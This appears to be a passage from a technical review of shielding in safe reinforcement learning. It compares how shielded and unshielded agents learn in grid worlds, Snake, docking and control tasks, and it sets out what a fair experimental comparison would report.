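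The unshielded agents' violation counts are 3,153 during training and 1,023 afterwards, the same as in the 2023 version of the earlier paper, even though that version averaged over six tasks instead of four. The researchers probably reused the earlier counts rather than measuring again. Carr and colleagues also say they can now handle tasks two orders of magnitude larger, but the largest task with a listed size has 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest one that a single shield could handle. For one larger task, the software reached the time limit before it could count the states.

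### Risk limits in MiniGridSafe

Pranger and Könighofer's lava and adversary grids belong to MiniGridSafe, their collection of test environments for shielding. In the lava grid, they compared agents shielded at risk limits of 0.01 and 0.001 with unshielded agents. The shielded agents used a version of PPO that accepts masks, while the unshielded agents used ordinary PPO. Each curve averages five runs.

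With either limit, the shielded agents learned early and rarely fell into the lava, while the unshielded agents kept falling. A few falls are expected even with a shield, because the limit applies to each action separately. An agent that takes a risk of 0.001 a hundred times has a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one accident. The stricter limit keeps the agent further from the lava and could lengthen its route, but the published curves give no exact figure for this drawback.

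In the adversary grid, the shield had a limit of zero and assumed that the adversary would make the worst possible move every time. The actual adversary followed a fixed patrol, so the shield was stricter than necessary, but the agent still learned to reach the goal quickly. The reward function may help to explain why the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary. The agent lost 1 when caught and 0.01 at every step, so if it avoided the adversary for 100 steps without finding the goal, it lost as much as if it had been caught at once.

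Some evidence suggests that agents also learn faster or better with a shield outside grid worlds, including in Oh and colleagues' driving task. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains controllers that choose both a control input and how long to hold it before the next update. Longer intervals are better because they require less communication. Without the shield and its override penalty, the mean interval fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a cart-pole and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a quadrotor. The cart-pole and quadrotor also strayed further from their target states. The test removed both the override and the penalty, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

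### Removing useless actions too

An older proposal, *Safety Through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024), narrows the agent's choice of actions further with a shield that also blocks actions that cannot be part of an optimal policy. The shield's designer lists the blocked actions by hand, and the list can be incomplete because the agent learns the rest from its rewards.

| Task | What the shield blocks | Episodes needed with the shield | Without a shield |
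|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | moving the cart away from the side to which the pole is falling, beyond 3 degrees | 200 | more than 500 |
| Lane keeping | steering further outwards when more than halfway to the edge | 40 | many more |
| Flappy Bird | flapping above the gap between the pipes, or not flapping below it | 1,550 | 1,750 |

These rules nearly specify how to do the task. In Flappy Bird, for example, they determine the correct move whenever the bird is above or below the gap. The faster learning is therefore weak evidence of how a shield would affect learning if its rules covered only danger. The researchers also ended each curve at its maximum, reasoning that users could keep the best policy, so the curves don't show any later collapse. Their analysis covers only deterministic environments.

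### Lower rewards and missed goals

In the same paper, Politowicz and colleagues also tested a conventional, precomputed shield of the kind that Alshiekh and colleagues introduced. In Flappy Bird, it prevented every unsafe action, but the agent never learned to play. The agent relied on the shield, which the researchers call a "crutch", to stay out of danger and did not learn what to do once it was safe. In lane keeping, the agent often let the car drift close to the edge of the road, and its best result was below the new method's.

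However, the comparison does not isolate the shield's effect. The agent recorded its proposed actions with the precomputed shield but the executed actions with the new one, so the learning tuples also differed. In lane keeping, the agent with the precomputed shield also had to choose from five steering actions instead of a continuous range. In cart-pole, that shield considered only the angle of the pole, although an episode also ends if the cart leaves its track. A third shield, which simulated future steps, led to the fastest learning in Flappy Bird but a lower final score than ordinary deep Q-learning.

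A shield can also keep the agent away from reward that involves some risk. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this in a two-player version of the game Snake, where a player wins by eating all of its own apples first or by cutting off the other snake. All the shielded deep Q-learning agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded one, but those with a risk limit of 1 per cent earned slightly less than one with a limit of 50 per cent. The strict shield kept the snake away from an apple whenever there was a slight chance of a collision, which gave the other snake time to eat all of its apples first.

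Caution can reduce reward more when time is limited. In the Refuel task from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, a rover with uncertain movements must cross a grid without running out of energy. In very short episodes, the unshielded agent earned more because it risked an empty battery and often reached the goal in under 13 steps. The shield made the rover go back to recharge, so the episode ended before it reached the goal. This disadvantage faded as episodes became longer.

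In another of these tasks, Evade, the shield had almost no effect on the trained agent's reward. An agent choosing actions at random escaped from a faster robot in only 8 per cent of episodes with the shield, compared with about 1 per cent without it. The shield rarely restricted the agent, and when it did, an equally good alternative was often available. The collisions it prevented were also unlikely, so they had reduced the unshielded agent's reward only slightly.

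Hamilton and colleagues' docking experiments include an unexplained failure. The researchers trained PPO agents with a backup-controller shield that simulated future steps, then tested the same agents with the shield on and off. The table shows how often the agents succeeded.

| Task | Override penalty in training | Success with the shield on | Success with the shield off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
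| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in 2D | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | yes | 89% | 92% |

Without a penalty for overrides, the agents docked in three dimensions only half of the time, even with the shield on. A penalty of 0.001 per override raised this to 89 per cent but lowered success in two dimensions from 92 to 73 per cent. Across the experiments, agents trained without a shield but with a penalty for violations were consistently among the best when tested with the shield off. For tasks that require safety during training, the researchers recommend a shield with an override penalty.

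### Relaxing or removing the shield

The last column of the docking table shows how much an agent can depend on its shield. In two-dimensional docking, removing the shield reduced success from 92 to 34 per cent for agents trained without a penalty. The penalty reduced this dependence but did not eliminate it. Dependence also varied among agents trained with identical settings, so it was partly a matter of chance.

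The Snake experiments separate the effect of the shield during training from its effect afterwards. The researchers rewarded the agent for cutting off its opponent, which encouraged it to take risks. Some versions of the agent received a penalty of 100 for every action the shield blocked in the current state, even if the agent had not proposed that action. Each entry in the table is the average reward over 1,000 test games, with the number of wins in brackets. The shield in the tests always had a limit of 1 per cent.

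| Training | Tested without a shield | Tested with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 78.1 (870) | 96.0 (913) |
| Shield, limit of 1% | 39.1 (698) | 93.3 (906) |
| Shield with penalties, limit of 1% | 60.3 (776) | 97.5 (919) |
| Shield with penalties, limit of 50% | 45.1 (741) | 96.9 (925) |

When tested without a shield, the agent that had trained without one performed by far the best, because it had learned from its own collisions. Penalties for actions that might lead to a collision only partly made up for the shielded agents' lack of this experience. The researchers suggest that such penalties are harder to learn from than collisions themselves.

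When tested with a shield, all four agents did about equally well, and the small differences in wins could be due to chance. Shielded training prevented collisions during learning but did not produce a clearly better player. If crashes are harmless, as in a simulator, designers could have trained this agent without a shield and added one afterwards.

The partial-observability experiments seem to contradict this, since early training with a shield still helped those agents after its removal. This is probably because they kept learning for another 4,000 episodes without the shield, when they could experience danger. The Snake agents had no training without the shield before their test.

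Removing the shield gradually led to far fewer safety violations than removing it suddenly. After sudden removal, the agent violated the safety rule in 1,867 training episodes, or 47 per cent of those without a shield. With gradual removal, it had only 27 violations in training, partly because the shield was still active some of the time. After training, there were 5 violations with gradual removal, 502 with sudden removal and 1,023 for the agent that had never had a shield. Gradual removal gives the agent occasional experience of danger while it still earns reward in most episodes, though even 5 violations may be too many if each one destroys a robot.

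Designers can also loosen a shield temporarily. Jansen and colleagues suggest doing so when the agent's reward stops improving and restoring the old threshold as soon as it makes progress. Under their relative rule, for example, lowering $\delta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 would allow actions up to 2.5 times as risky as the safest one, instead of twice. The extra freedom might help the agent past an obstacle, but it exposes the agent to more risk because its reward has stalled, without evidence that the actions are safer.

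*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead relaxes the shield as a learned model improves, much like the robust version of the adaptive shield by Brorholt and colleagues. Its safety guarantee holds with high confidence throughout training.

The opposite schedule, with a stricter shield after training, can make sense when the shield's model is incomplete. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) treats insufficiently explored behaviour as unsafe only in the final shield, because applying this rule during training would stop the agent from exploring that behaviour.

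### What a fair comparison would report

Most of these experiments use small simulated tasks, and in most of them the researchers tested a shield they had developed themselves. Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce published results on safe reinforcement learning using the original code, and almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once they made the comparisons consistent. In some studies, only the safe agents started from easier states. In others, the ordinary agents had to continue after a crash that no real vehicle would survive, or the researchers tuned their own method but left the baseline at its default settings.

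In another Snake experiment, a simple Q-learning agent won 96 of 100 games with its shield and 54 after training without one, but the comparison was unequal. The agent's only input was the distance to the next apple, so it could not have learned to avoid the other snake, while the shield had a full model of both snakes. A fairer baseline agent would at least observe the same dangers as the shield, like the unshielded Obstacle agent that received the list of allowed actions.

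Researchers should also report task success separately from penalties for accidents. In the lava grid, an agent that reaches the goal in 90 per cent of episodes and falls into the lava in the other 10 per cent has an average reward of 0.8. An agent that reaches the goal in 80 per cent of episodes and runs out of time in the rest has the same average. The reward curve doesn't show that the first agent is better at the task and the second is safer. If the unshielded agent's reward includes a penalty for crashes, a shield can raise the curve by preventing crashes, even if the agent has learned nothing more about the task.

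The choice of horizontal axis for learning curves also affects how shielded and unshielded agents compare. Shielded episodes last longer because they don't end in early crashes, so a shielded agent gets more experience from the same number of episodes. The Snake researchers therefore compared their deep Q-learning agents by training steps instead of episodes. A complete comparison would also include the time needed to build the shield, which was about 2.7 hours for the largest set of sub-shields that Carr and colleagues computed.

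Researchers should test agents trained with and without a shield, each with the shield on and off, as in the Snake table. They should use several training runs, the same starting states and equal tuning effort, and include an unshielded agent with a well-chosen violation penalty. In some tasks, the best safe route should run close to a danger, because a shield that forbids too much may not reduce reward when the route stays far away.
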